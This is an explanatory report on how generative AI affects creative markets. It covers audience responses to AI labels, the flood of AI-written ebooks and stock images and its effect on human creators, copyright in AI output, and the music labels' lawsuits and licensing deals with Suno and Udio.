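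Readers who knew that AI wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. But they offered only 0.2 cents less money for it, or about 1%, and almost the same amount of work. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.5 standard deviations but made no clear difference to what they actually offered.

The experiment rules out a large penalty, but it could have missed one as small as the lower ratings would predict. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, so the fall of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings would predict offers about 1.3 cents lower. The experiment could rule out only a fall in offers of more than 0.18 standard deviations. That limit would be 2.7 cents if offers had a standard deviation of around 15 cents, which is plausible for answers between 0 and 50.

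People also made their offers midway through the story, when many may have wanted to know the ending regardless of who wrote it. Someone choosing a book in a shop doesn't have that curiosity yet, and might put down the one with an AI label.

### A market for games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in which games designed by people competed with games designed by AI. In July 2026 they recruited 296 Americans, who designed games and then bid for other people's. Each designer started with a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and improved it over three rounds, testing it between rounds. In each round, the designer sent written instructions to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic AI model that rewrote the code.

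For the AI-designed games, another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a single description of a better game and passed it to the same coding model. Sonnet could not test the result or ask for changes.

Buyers tried the plain game and the improved one, then named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the improved one for at least a minute. The designer received that amount as a bonus. The researchers told only some buyers whether a person working with AI or an AI alone had designed each game.

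They then had 180 creative professionals design games in the same way, including 51 people from the video-game industry. In a third study, 549 new buyers bid for 503 games by the professionals, 388 by the original amateurs and 297 by AI. Some buyers learned who had designed each game and some didn't. One group of those who did also learned that the human designers would receive the amount the buyers bid.

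In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. In the third study, professionals did slightly better than amateurs, but buyers still offered 0.16 standard deviations less for the professionals' games than for the AI's. Buyers found the AI's games more fun, more creative and more polished. The AI's instructions averaged 235 words, compared with 89 for a professional's three messages together and 60 for an amateur's, so its games may have drawn higher offers partly because it put more ideas into each one.

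The designers did not expect this. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs predicted that their own games would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds after reading it. They also overestimated what their own games would fetch. Amateurs expected 52 cents and received 37, while professionals expected 55 and received 35.

Telling buyers who had designed a game made little difference to the AI's lead:

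| | AI's lead when buyers didn't know | AI's lead when buyers knew |
|---|---:|---:|
| First study | 11.8 cents | 7.5 cents |
| First and third studies together | 6.8 cents | 6.0 cents |

The study found no intrinsic preference for human-made games. When buyers learned who had designed each game, the AI's lead fell by only 0.8 cents overall, which could easily be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they remembered them correctly for 92.8% of games. Without labels, they couldn't tell who had designed a game, and put the chance of a human designer at about 58% for human-designed games and 59% for AI-designed ones.

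The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so a preference for human designers worth up to about 7 cents a game is still possible. A penalty of 6.2%, the average in the writing experiments, would be about 3 cents on a 47-cent game. A small label penalty would fit both sets of results.

A more serious limitation is that the "human" games were AI-assisted. Buyers compared them with games made by AI alone, so both labels mentioned AI. Readers in the writing experiments also penalised AI-assisted work, so buyers may have valued both kinds of game less. The experiment did not test what people would pay for a game made without AI.

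The sums are also unusual. Offers averaged 37 cents for about a minute's play, roughly twice the cost per minute of an American cinema ticket. People may spend a bonus more freely than their own money.

### Why the results disagree

The best-supported explanation is that what people say differs from what they pay. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Abel and Johnson asked a similar question right after people had made real offers, and the share who agreed was only half as large. Even those who agreed behaved much like everyone else. Ratings fall between stated preferences and payments, because a low score costs the rater nothing but still reflects a reaction to a particular work.

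The type of good probably matters too. Luminate found that people were least opposed to AI in video games, with 40% neither more nor less interested, compared with about a third for other media. Games may therefore be an easy case for AI, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the AI label made little difference to payments for a short story either. In earlier experiments described by Stammer and colleagues, an AI label lowered liking for classical music but not for electronic music, though their own study found no difference between genres.

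Both payment experiments let people sample the work before making an offer. Once people have played a game, they know whether they enjoyed it, so the label adds little information. Cinemagoers have to decide before seeing the film, so a label could hurt sales of a cinema film more than those of a short drama with free opening episodes, even if viewers would enjoy both equally.

People may value a work more when they can see that someone struggled to make it, but this effect is harder to assess. The buyers in the first games study had just designed games themselves and knew what the work involved, but they still didn't favour human designers. However, designing a game took little effort, since it only meant typing 60 words to a coding model. People might respond very differently to a singer who has trained for twenty years.

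Neither payment experiment tested attachment to a known artist. The game designers were strangers, and although Abel and Johnson's readers saw a short biography of Brown, probably few had read him before. Several of Stammer and colleagues' listeners said that an artist's personality or the history behind a song affected their judgement, and fans who follow a singer for years are paying for these things. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their results extend to markets with superstars, such as music.

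Uncertainty about which works are AI-made may also hide a label penalty. In the music experiment, people who knew that some excerpts were AI liked the music no more than those who knew that all of it was. If suspicion does as much harm as certainty, an AI label does no further harm, while a believable human label can still help. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes a related result with Airbnb profiles. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when readers believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles, and streaming services now contain a similar mixture of human and AI work.

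### Would people pay extra for human-made work?

Some writers expect human-made work to become more valuable as machine-made work becomes abundant. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* compares human effort to handmade furniture, which became a luxury after factories began making furniture cheaply. Woodbridge and O'Hare call authenticity "the new scarcity". The hypothesis is that people will pay an authenticity premium, an extra amount for a work because a person made it, on top of anything they would pay for better quality.

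Much of the evidence usually cited for a premium on human-made work is evidence of a penalty for the AI label. If people pay less for AI songs and the same amount for human ones, human musicians earn no more than before. To show a premium, researchers would need to sell the same work with a human label, an AI label and no label, and find that people paid more for the human-labelled version than for the unlabelled one. The soundtrack experiment comes closest to this design, but it measured liking rather than what people paid, and its human label was ambiguous.

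In its summary of the picture experiments, Columbia Business School suggests that human artists may be able to keep their prices up by clearly contrasting their work with AI work. The idea is reasonable, but people's opinions of a picture's value are weaker evidence than purchases.

Two sets of auctions should provide better evidence. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a trial to find human and AI pictures that people can't tell apart, then auction them for real money. Heinrich (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a larger follow-up for June and July 2026, which would also auction mugs printed with human or AI poems and tell only some bidders who wrote them. Both registrations describe plans and report no results. People can also own a picture or a mug and show it to visitors, so a premium in these auctions might not carry over to a song on a streaming service.

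The price of a song or film rarely depends on who made it. A streaming service doesn't charge listeners more to play a human singer, and a cinema usually charges about the same for any film. Any premium for human work would therefore have to come from a larger audience. In the earlier invented example, with a million ticket buyers, tickets would have to cost $52.50 for the live-action film to break even, but only $5 for the AI version. At the same ticket price, the live-action film would need more than ten times the AI version's audience to break even.

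## What happens to a market when new works become almost free to make?

Large numbers of cheap AI titles can shrink the audience that human-made work needs to cover its costs, but they can also give people works they like that otherwise wouldn't exist. The best measurements of both effects come from books and stock images.

### More attempts, more hits

Because hits are so hard to predict, one way to get more of them is to make more titles. If each title has an independent chance h of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit in n attempts is

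1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Attempts | One title in 1,000 is a hit | One in 10,000 | One in 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 9.5% |

If one title in 1,000 becomes a hit, releasing 1,000 titles gives a 63% chance of at least one hit, and releasing 10,000 makes a hit almost certain. But if the extra titles are so much worse that the overall hit rate falls to one in 10,000, the chance stays at 63%.

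*Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2016) applies this reasoning to recorded music after digital technology made songs cheaper to release. If record companies could predict success perfectly, they would already release all the best songs, and additional ones would appeal only to small audiences. Because they can't, some of the additional songs turn out to be among the best. In the paper's model, tripling the number of new songs helped listeners much more when success was hard to predict, perhaps more than ten times as much.

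AI can change the quality of the work itself, whereas digital distribution didn't change who wrote and played the songs. Cheap production can add a lot of decent work without adding any more of the best. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) illustrate this in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* with a market that grows from 200,000 titles to 1 million while average quality falls by half a standard deviation. If quality follows a bell curve, the number of very good titles (two standard deviations above the old average) rises from about 4,550 to 6,210, but the number of exceptional ones (three standard deviations above it) falls from about 270 to 233.

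### Finding the hits

People also have to find the good titles. Suppose an audience has time to try 1,000 new titles a year. At first people make 1,000 titles, one of which is a hit, and the audience finds it. Then AI adds 9,000 titles with a hit rate of one in 10,000. The market now contains 1.9 hits on average, but an audience that picks at random tries only a tenth of the titles and finds an average of 0.19 hits. The audience finds less than a fifth as many hits as before, even though more exist, an effect economists call search congestion.

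A recommendation system can help only if it is very good. In this example, it would have to discard 8,100 of the 10,000 titles without losing a hit for the audience to find as many hits as it did at the start. *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* says that the earlier growth in music releases could likewise help listeners only if they could sift through the releases. Internet radio and online reviewers made that easier.

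### The flood of books on Amazon

Amazon's ebook store is the best-measured case. About 100,000 new English-language ebooks appeared there each month from 2020 to mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel randomly sampled about 331,000 of the ten million ebooks released between 2020 and 2025. They had no sales figures, so they counted the reader ratings each book had received by April 2026 and adjusted for its time on sale. In older data, the correlation between ratings and sales reached 0.6 about seven months after publication, so ratings are a usable but rough substitute for sales.

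They then ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 of the books through an AI detector made by Pangram Labs. They counted a book as an AI book if the detector found any AI text, so many of the AI books may be partly human-written. The last column of the table shows how much better off the AI books made readers, according to the model described below.

| Year | New ebooks | Share with AI text | Gain to readers from AI books |
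|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | Near zero | – |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 7.2% |

The number of books without detected AI text stayed between about 1.2 million and 1.5 million a year. As with the songs uploaded to Deezer, AI books have so far added to human ones instead of replacing them.

Readers use the AI books much less. An AI book gets 61% fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month, and its average star rating is lower. In categories where releases grew fastest, the 200 most popular new books each month were no more popular than before, but the books ranked below them were more popular than before. This is what the bell-curve example would predict.

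Much of the gap comes from who chooses to use AI. In a separate sample from eight narrow categories, more than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by returning authors. Among the returning authors, those whose earlier books had done poorly were the most likely to use it. AI books from 2025 in this sample had 78% fewer ratings than the others, but when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was only 29%. The harm from AI itself may be smaller still, since authors may use it on the projects they care least about.

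The gap is also narrowing. In 2023 it was 89% across all authors in this sample and 35% for books by the same author. Authors did not do noticeably better as they gained experience with AI, so Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the improvement to better models.

Authors who were already publishing before the AI boom have released more books since 2024, and their output of books written without AI has been stable. The boom hasn't driven them out of writing, although the number of books they publish doesn't measure how much they earn.

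### What were the extra books worth to readers?

Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid for something, minus what they did pay. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated it with a nested logit model, which infers how much people value each book from how many of them choose it. If a book disappeared, some of its readers would pick another book and others would go without. The model uses a number between 0 and 1 to represent how easily one book can replace another, and the economists set it to 0.443, based on their own earlier research. They then removed all the AI books from the model and calculated how much worse off readers would be.

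Their results imply that AI books accounted for about 12% of the use of new ebooks in 2025. The gain to readers was only 7.2%, because without the AI books many would have found something else they liked nearly as much. The gain could be as low as 3.2% if books replace one another more easily than the economists assumed, or as high as 9.8% if they do so less easily.

The estimates have become more cautious with each revision. In January 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel suggested that AI could eventually raise readers' surplus by a quarter to a half. The 7% figure for 2025 comes from their May version. In the latest version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they write that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly", which seems a fair description of a 7% gain from more than twice as many books.

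NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the study that separated the effects of quality and quantity. If the number of books had stayed the same, their lower average quality would have reduced consumer surplus by 13%. The increase in releases, from 3.6 million in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25, turned that loss into a gain of about 5%.

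The model leaves out search congestion. In it, adding a title can never make readers worse off, because they can ignore books they don't want without any effort. The economics blog Conversable Economist states the same condition, calling the wider choice a modest gain if people can easily ignore the low-quality output. If readers spend much longer looking for something to read, the true gain is smaller and could even be a loss.

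### Did human authors earn less?

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full texts of 14,419 self-published ebooks, in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, through Pangram's AI-text detector. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. The researchers also had daily sales figures from a major publisher.

Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles and earned 11.3% of the revenue around their release. Their share of all sales in the sample grew from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

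Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per title fell by more than half. This comparison exaggerates the decline because the sample includes only books released since January 2023. Every book was new in the first quarter, but by 2026 most were probably past their best sales.

A fairer comparison covers only each book's advance orders and first three months on sale. On that measure, revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres, even among books with no AI text. It rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the group where AI books arrived last and were least common. Both facts suggest that AI books are taking money from human authors. But average revenue rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, so something else must also have been affecting sales.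 The genres also differ in many other ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their evidence as observational.

These results don't necessarily contradict Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that human-written books kept their readers. Self-published genre fiction is a small part of the ebook market and probably one of the easiest for AI to enter, because its readers get through a lot of similar books.

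Human authors' lead over AI books in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more books were available on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers can try an unfamiliar book at no extra charge, which makes it easier for unknown authors to find readers, whether or not they used AI.

Some producers are following the many-attempts strategy. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass describes a man who has 445 ChatGPT-written books on Amazon and tries to add ten a week, though some have never sold a copy. Another producer, known as Coral Hart, released 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 each. The best-selling AI book in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample sold 80,431 copies in a year, bringing in $643,000 before Amazon took its share.

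### Crowding out in a market for images

Crowding out happens when competition from AI works means that human-made works sell less, get less attention or are produced in smaller numbers. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied this effect on a large website that sells stock images to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them. For copyright reasons, it still banned them from branded content, such as pictures of Starbucks or Chanel products.

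Goldberg and Lam collected nearly 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms and used a method called difference-in-differences to compare changes under ordinary terms, such as "tennis ball", with changes under branded ones. If uploads grew by 150% under ordinary terms and 10% under branded ones, they would attribute the difference to AI, because other changes to the site should have affected both. This method could exaggerate AI's effect if artists responded to AI by switching from ordinary images to branded ones, but the results were similar when Goldberg and Lam gave more weight to branded images that looked least like the ordinary ones.

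The newest figures come from a May 2026 abstract in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026):

| Change caused by AI | All images | Non-AI images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images produced | +136% | –15% |
| Active artists | +47% | –29% |
| Sales | +82% | –28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

Buyers wanted the AI images, since total sales rose by 82%. But artists working without AI sold 28% fewer images, and many left the market. Those who left seem to have been the weaker ones, which would explain why the average quality of non-AI images rose slightly.

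Goldberg and Lam define "quality" narrowly. They trained a model on images from before the AI policy to predict which ones would sell, then used it to score the new ones. A high score means an image resembles what buyers used to choose, not that it is original. The evidence on variety is also mixed. In the 2025 version, Goldberg and Lam found that AI increased variety overall, but in the 2026 abstract they add that AI images cluster around similar characteristics and that other artists have moved into niches.

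Artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, reacted similarly. In October 2022, Anlatan released an image generator that was unusually good at this style. Within weeks, about 22% of new illustrations on the site were AI-generated, but only 4% of comics were, because the technology often failed to keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) compared illustrators with comic artists in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* and found that illustrators who didn't use AI posted 10.1% less than they otherwise would have. Those who linked to commercial sites posted 14.3% less.

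Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, which matters because artists turn attention into paid subscriptions and commissions. The losses were larger for artists who drew characters from franchises that attracted many AI images. The most exposed illustrators began drawing characters from a wider range of franchises.

### When buyers can't tell good work from bad

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad goods can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. His example was used cars, but the same thing could happen with films. Suppose half of new films are good and worth $12 to a viewer, and half are bad and worth $4. A viewer who can't tell which is which will pay at most the average, $8. If a good film costs $9 per viewer to make and a bad one costs $2, the makers of good films lose money and stop. Viewers learn to expect bad films and won't pay more than $4.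 Good films disappear, even though viewers would have paid up to $12 for films that cost $9 to make.

On a streaming service, every song costs the listener the same, so people respond to bad songs by giving up on unfamiliar music. Suppose one new song in 20 suits a listener, who gives each song 30 seconds. Finding a good one takes ten minutes on average. If the service adds an equal number of unlabelled songs that this listener would never like, it takes twenty minutes. When listeners give up and return to artists they know, all newcomers, including human ones, have more trouble finding an audience.

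Buyers in the games experiment offered more for the AI's games than for those made by people, so AI works aren't always the lemons. But some people care whether a human made a work, and they can't find out without a label. Creators who use AI may have good reason not to disclose it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) notes that identical AI content can attract very different engagement depending on whether its creator discloses the AI.

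Reputation is one defence against bad books, because an author with loyal readers has a lot to lose by publishing one. But a producer can easily abandon one pen name and start another, so reputation does little to deter people who publish under 21 names.

Staff at the image website reviewed every submission, and the site suspended artists who lied about using AI. Sales grew, but that doesn't show what would have happened without the checks and labels. Amazon asks authors to declare AI-generated text but doesn't tell readers. The market for human-written books has survived anyway, perhaps partly because star ratings steer people away from bad books. But ratings depend on somebody trying each book first, and the more titles there are, the fewer early readers each one gets.

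Recommendation systems can do some of the sifting, but they mostly promote whatever holds people's attention. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites Spotify's position that responsibly disclosing AI use is no reason to rank a track lower. Spotify later decided to stop recommending AI Personas by default, which filters songs by who made them, regardless of quality. In the earlier example with 10,000 titles, such a filter would let the audience find the one human-made hit again but would hide the 0.9 hits made by AI.

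### What carries over to music and film?

Stanford Graduate School of Business presents the image study as a glimpse of the future of music, novels and films. The closest parallels to stock images are background music, sound effects and stock footage, which businesses also usually buy without caring who made them. Their makers could plausibly lose sales on the scale that stock artists did. Singers with devoted fans are much safer. Stock image buyers also prefer pictures nobody else has used, which favours a large supply of new ones, whereas a song often becomes more appealing once everyone knows it.

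Music streaming works much like Kindle Unlimited, but AI music has a far smaller share of streaming than AI books have of Kindle Unlimited. By the formula Reimers and Waldfogel used for books, AI music's 0.3% share of Spotify's royalties would imply that it raises listeners' surplus by at most about 0.2%. Their 7% estimate for books therefore doesn't apply to music, though AI songs could become more popular as models improve, as AI books did.

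The finding that AI adds decent titles but no top ones doesn't fit Chinese short dramas, where the AI-generated *Armed into the Song Dynasty* was among the biggest hits of 2026. Comic artists on Pixiv were protected in 2022 because AI struggled to keep characters consistent between images. Drama producers can't count on the same protection, because reference images now help video models keep characters consistent.

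The many-attempts argument works much better for songs and short dramas than for cinema films. Generating 1,000 songs at eight cents each costs $80, while 1,000 films at *Sanxingdui*'s minimum budget would cost $1.5 billion. But a song counts as an attempt only if somebody hears it, and promoting all 1,000 would cost $450,000 at the $450 per song assumed in the earlier break-even example.

The steady output of established authors is a poor guide to film, because authors can keep writing in their spare time even if their income falls, while a live-action film needs investors who expect to get their money back. Search congestion is less of a danger in cinemas, because they have few screens and choose what to show. A thousand extra AI features would mostly end up on streaming services and free video sites, where viewers would have to do more of the choosing themselves.

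## Who owns an AI-generated work, and who must be paid for the training data?

In the United States, nobody owns the copyright in a song or picture that AI generated from prompts alone, so anyone can copy it, sell it or put it in an advertisement without paying its maker. Record companies and music publishers say they own much of the music used to train AI generators, and they want the companies that build the generators to pay for it.

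### What a producer loses without copyright

Copyright lets owners stop other people from selling copies, which helps them recover the first-copy cost. Suppose the invented song that cost $500 to make and promote has no copyright, and other people upload copies that take half of its plays. The song must then reach about 33,300 listeners, instead of 16,700, for its maker to break even. Copiers spend almost nothing because they can wait to see which songs people like.

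The maker of an AI-generated work can earn money even without copyright. Streaming services pay uploaders under contract, and AI music earned about $13.4 million on Spotify in five months, although copyright probably covers few of the recordings. Being first helps, as does having a name that listeners search for. An ad-funded short drama may earn most of its revenue before copies spread.

Licensing is much harder. A streaming service might pay $2.5 million for the exclusive right to show a film, but not if its rivals could show it for free.

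### What US law protects

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture that his program, the Creativity Machine, had made on its own, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2025 that only works created by a person qualify for copyright. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. It could still take up the question in another case, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out.

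Thaler's case doesn't settle how much a person has to contribute. The most detailed official guidance is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), though courts don't have to follow it. The office concludes that prompts alone are not enough with current technology, because the model determines how they are carried out. As an example, officials asked a chatbot for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The model supplied the cat's breed and pose, left out the detailed wood they had requested, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat.

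Revising a prompt hundreds of times doesn't make the output copyrightable, because copyright protects originality, not effort. The US Copyright Office compares each revision to rolling the dice again, and it doesn't count picking the best result as authorship either. On this view, Foyege, who reruns a prompt until he gets the performance he wants, would not own the clip he chooses.

People can gain copyright by adding something of their own to AI-generated work. One artist drew a mask with roses and had a model turn the drawing into a realistic image. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the parts of the drawing still visible in the image, but not the generated lighting and texture. For a comic book with AI pictures, it registered the human-written text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures. Edits to particular parts of an AI image can also qualify if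 they are creative enough.

A film containing AI effects keeps its copyright, although the effects alone have none. *Sanxingdui* had human writers, and its team assembled more than 100 versions of the whole film. Under the US Copyright Office's principles, copyright would probably cover the script and the selection and order of the shots. A rival could not sell the film, but might be able to reuse a generated shot of the ancient city.

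In September 2024, a man sued to challenge the rule on prompts after the Copyright Office refused to register a picture he had refined with more than 600 prompts (Nolan and Fitzgerald, *Human Input Necessary for Copyrightability of Works Created with Artificial Intelligence*). Universal Music supports the rule and compared a prompter to someone who asks a musician friend for a love song and then claims to have co-written it (Complete Music Update, 2025). Universal also benefits from the rule, because AI songs without copyright are weaker competitors.

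Some people told the Copyright Office that protecting AI output would encourage more creative work, but the office was not persuaded. For works that are cheap to make, the market since then supports its decision, as people upload about 90,000 AI tracks a day to Deezer without needing copyright as an incentive. The argument for protection is stronger for an expensive film, but such films usually involve enough human writing and editing to have some protection already.

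### How a Chinese court reached a different result

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man owned the copyright in a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, the U.S. Copyright Office reports. He had chosen more than 150 prompts and then made adjustments, and the court found that the picture reflected his personal choices. The court agreed with U.S. authorities that copyright requires a human author, but it differed from them in accepting that choosing and refining prompts can make someone an author.

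The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts, but if they follow it, people like Jiang Lan, who wrote prompts of one or two thousand characters for each scene of *Guixu*, would have a good claim to their footage.

Japanese guidelines also take account of how detailed the prompts were and how many attempts the user made. A British law that predates generative AI gives 50 years of protection to some computer-generated works that have no human author. The law treats whoever made the arrangements for the work as its author.

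### One song under both approaches

A song carries separate rights in the composition and the recording (Library of Congress, 2025). The poet Telisha Jones says she writes the lyrics for Xania Monet's songs and a model generates the tune, the voice and the instruments.

| Part of the song | US Copyright Office's approach | Beijing court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | Protected | Protected |
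| Generated tune | Not protected | Possibly, if the poet refined it extensively |
| Generated voice and instruments | Not protected | Possibly, if the poet refined them extensively |
| Creative editing of many generated sections | The editing, but not the sections themselves | Probably protected |

The second column is an extrapolation, because the Beijing case was about a picture. Jones asks for a certain tempo and a few instruments, which might be too little for copyright even there.

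In the US, the lyrics protect more of the song than the table suggests. Anyone who copies the whole recording also copies the words, so the poet can object. But a rival could remove the vocals and use the backing, or write new words for the tune. An advertiser normally pays for both the composition and the recording, but here the poet could charge only for the lyrics. An instrumental made from prompts alone would have no copyright protection.

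Putting lyrics to an AI-generated tune doesn't create an additional copyright in the combination. The Copyright Office generally considers two or three elements too few for a protected arrangement, and gives words plus music as an example. This helps explain why record companies became less interested in Xania Monet after learning about Suno's role.

### The lawsuits and the settlements

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and its rival Udio in June 2024, accusing them of copying recordings to train their models. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and Suno soon afterwards.

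The settlements put very different limits on users. Under the Universal deal, songs made on Udio have to stay in its app, which infuriated subscribers who had been using them elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025). Universal calls this a "walled garden". The restriction keeps the songs from competing for streaming royalties, but it makes Udio much less useful to anyone who wants to publish music. Warner's deal let Suno keep downloads, according to Music In Africa's *Artist coalition urges music community to reject Suno AI platform*, and Suno later capped them.

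Suno also promised Warner that it would replace its existing models with licensed ones. It launched the v6 models on 9 September 2026 with Warner, BMG and Believe, and said it would retire all older models. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, says Suno trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and user data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). The user data records which of two generated versions of a song people preferred, and Suno says this data doesn't include audio that users uploaded.

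Brody told Axios that the licensed music was Warner's. The companies said Suno was now adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists. Suno has disclosed very little else. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, notes that Suno didn't say in its announcement which catalogues it used or how much music they contained.

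Believe blocked the distribution of Suno songs in April, but its artists can now choose to take part in Suno's new products, and Believe can distribute eligible songs made on Suno. Brody says "phase two" of the partnerships involves products in which artists opt in and get paid.

### Has Universal settled with Suno?

Universal has settled with Udio but not with Suno. On 18 September 2026, Universal and Sony companies filed a second suit against Suno over 60,202 more recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Some reports imply that Universal has settled with Suno too. For example, in June 2026 the subheading of Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) mentioned only Sony's cases as unsettled.

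Suno's Brody says the v6 training data includes nothing from Universal or Sony. On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the labels' second suit until it rules on the first (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, said in October that Suno had used copyrighted works without a valid licence (Schwarzkopp, *Lucian Grainge glaubt nicht daran, dass KI echte Musiker:innen ersetzen wird*, 2026). His conditions for a deal include consent from artists and fair pay.

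Suno retired its old models, but the dispute continues. The labels now argue that Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

### The other open cases

The table adds two sources to those above, Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026) and Chen's *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (2026).

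| Who sued Suno | When | Claim or latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony, first suit | June 2024 | 560 recordings; requests for a ruling without a trial due by 22 June 2027 |
| Koda, Danish songwriters' society | November 2025 | Case in Copenhagen |
| GEMA, German songwriters' society | – | Won in Munich on 31 July 2026 |
| Round Hill, music publisher | August 2026 | Says damages could exceed $1 billion |
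| Jason Isbell and three other artists | September 2026 | Unauthorised use of names and likenesses |
| SOCAN, Canadian songwriters' society | September 2026 | Case in Canada's Federal Court |
| Universal and Sony, second suit | September 2026 | 60,202 recordings; Suno wants it paused |
| Reservoir, music publisher | October 2026 | Songs by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash, Madonna and others |
| Owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music | November 2026 | Copyright infringement |

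More than 1,800 independent artists were also supporting class actions against Suno and Udio by June 2026, Reuters reported.

The possible cost to Suno varies enormously. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest awards reserved for deliberate infringement. If each recording in the second suit qualified separately, the total would be between

60,202 × $750 = $45 million and 60,202 × $150,000 = $9 billion.

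Suno could afford the lower figure, but the higher one is well above its $5.4 billion valuation.

### What licences do to the market

Suno's deals give rights holders a share of its revenue, but the terms are secret. If the share were 20% of its $300 million a year, rights holders would receive $60 million a year, or $30 per subscriber. That $60 million is nearly twice what Suno spent on computing between January 2024 and autumn 2025, so licensing music could easily cost a song-generation company more than computing does.

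Such a fee would do little to reduce the number of songs. If Suno passed a 20% share on to customers in full, each download would cost a little over 60 cents instead of 50.

Upfront payments and legal bills are a heavier burden for small developers than for large ones, whereas a percentage of revenue is equally heavy for both. An advance of $10 million would be about 3% of Suno's annual revenue, but more than three times the $3 million that a start-up would earn from 20,000 subscribers paying $150 a year. A new developer would also have to negotiate with many rights holders, any of whom could refuse. Licensing therefore favours companies that have already raised a lot of money, including Suno, which built its business before it had licences.

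Licences also favour the owners of large catalogues. The labels' second complaint quotes Suno as saying it trained an earlier model on tens of millions of recordings. If $60 million a year were split equally among 30 million recordings, each would earn $2. A company with a million recordings would receive $2 million, while a musician with 50 would get $100. Real contracts may divide the money very differently.

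Musicians don't automatically receive the money that record labels get from AI settlements. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over this money, Tech Times reports.

### Should developers have to pay?

One argument for making developers pay is that a song generator uses recordings to make products that compete with them, so its owner profits from musicians' work while reducing their income. The labels call this market dilution, and they point out in their second complaint that AI tracks make up more than half of new uploads to Deezer. Uploads are poor evidence of lost income, though, because few people play these tracks. Universal's digital chief, Michael Nash, told investors that AI music makes up less than 0.5% of genuine listening and doesn't threaten revenue. Wieduwilt reports that a technology lobby group cited this as an admission that undermines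 Universal's case. The stock-image study gives the labels better support, since artists working without AI sold 28% fewer images, but it covers a different market.

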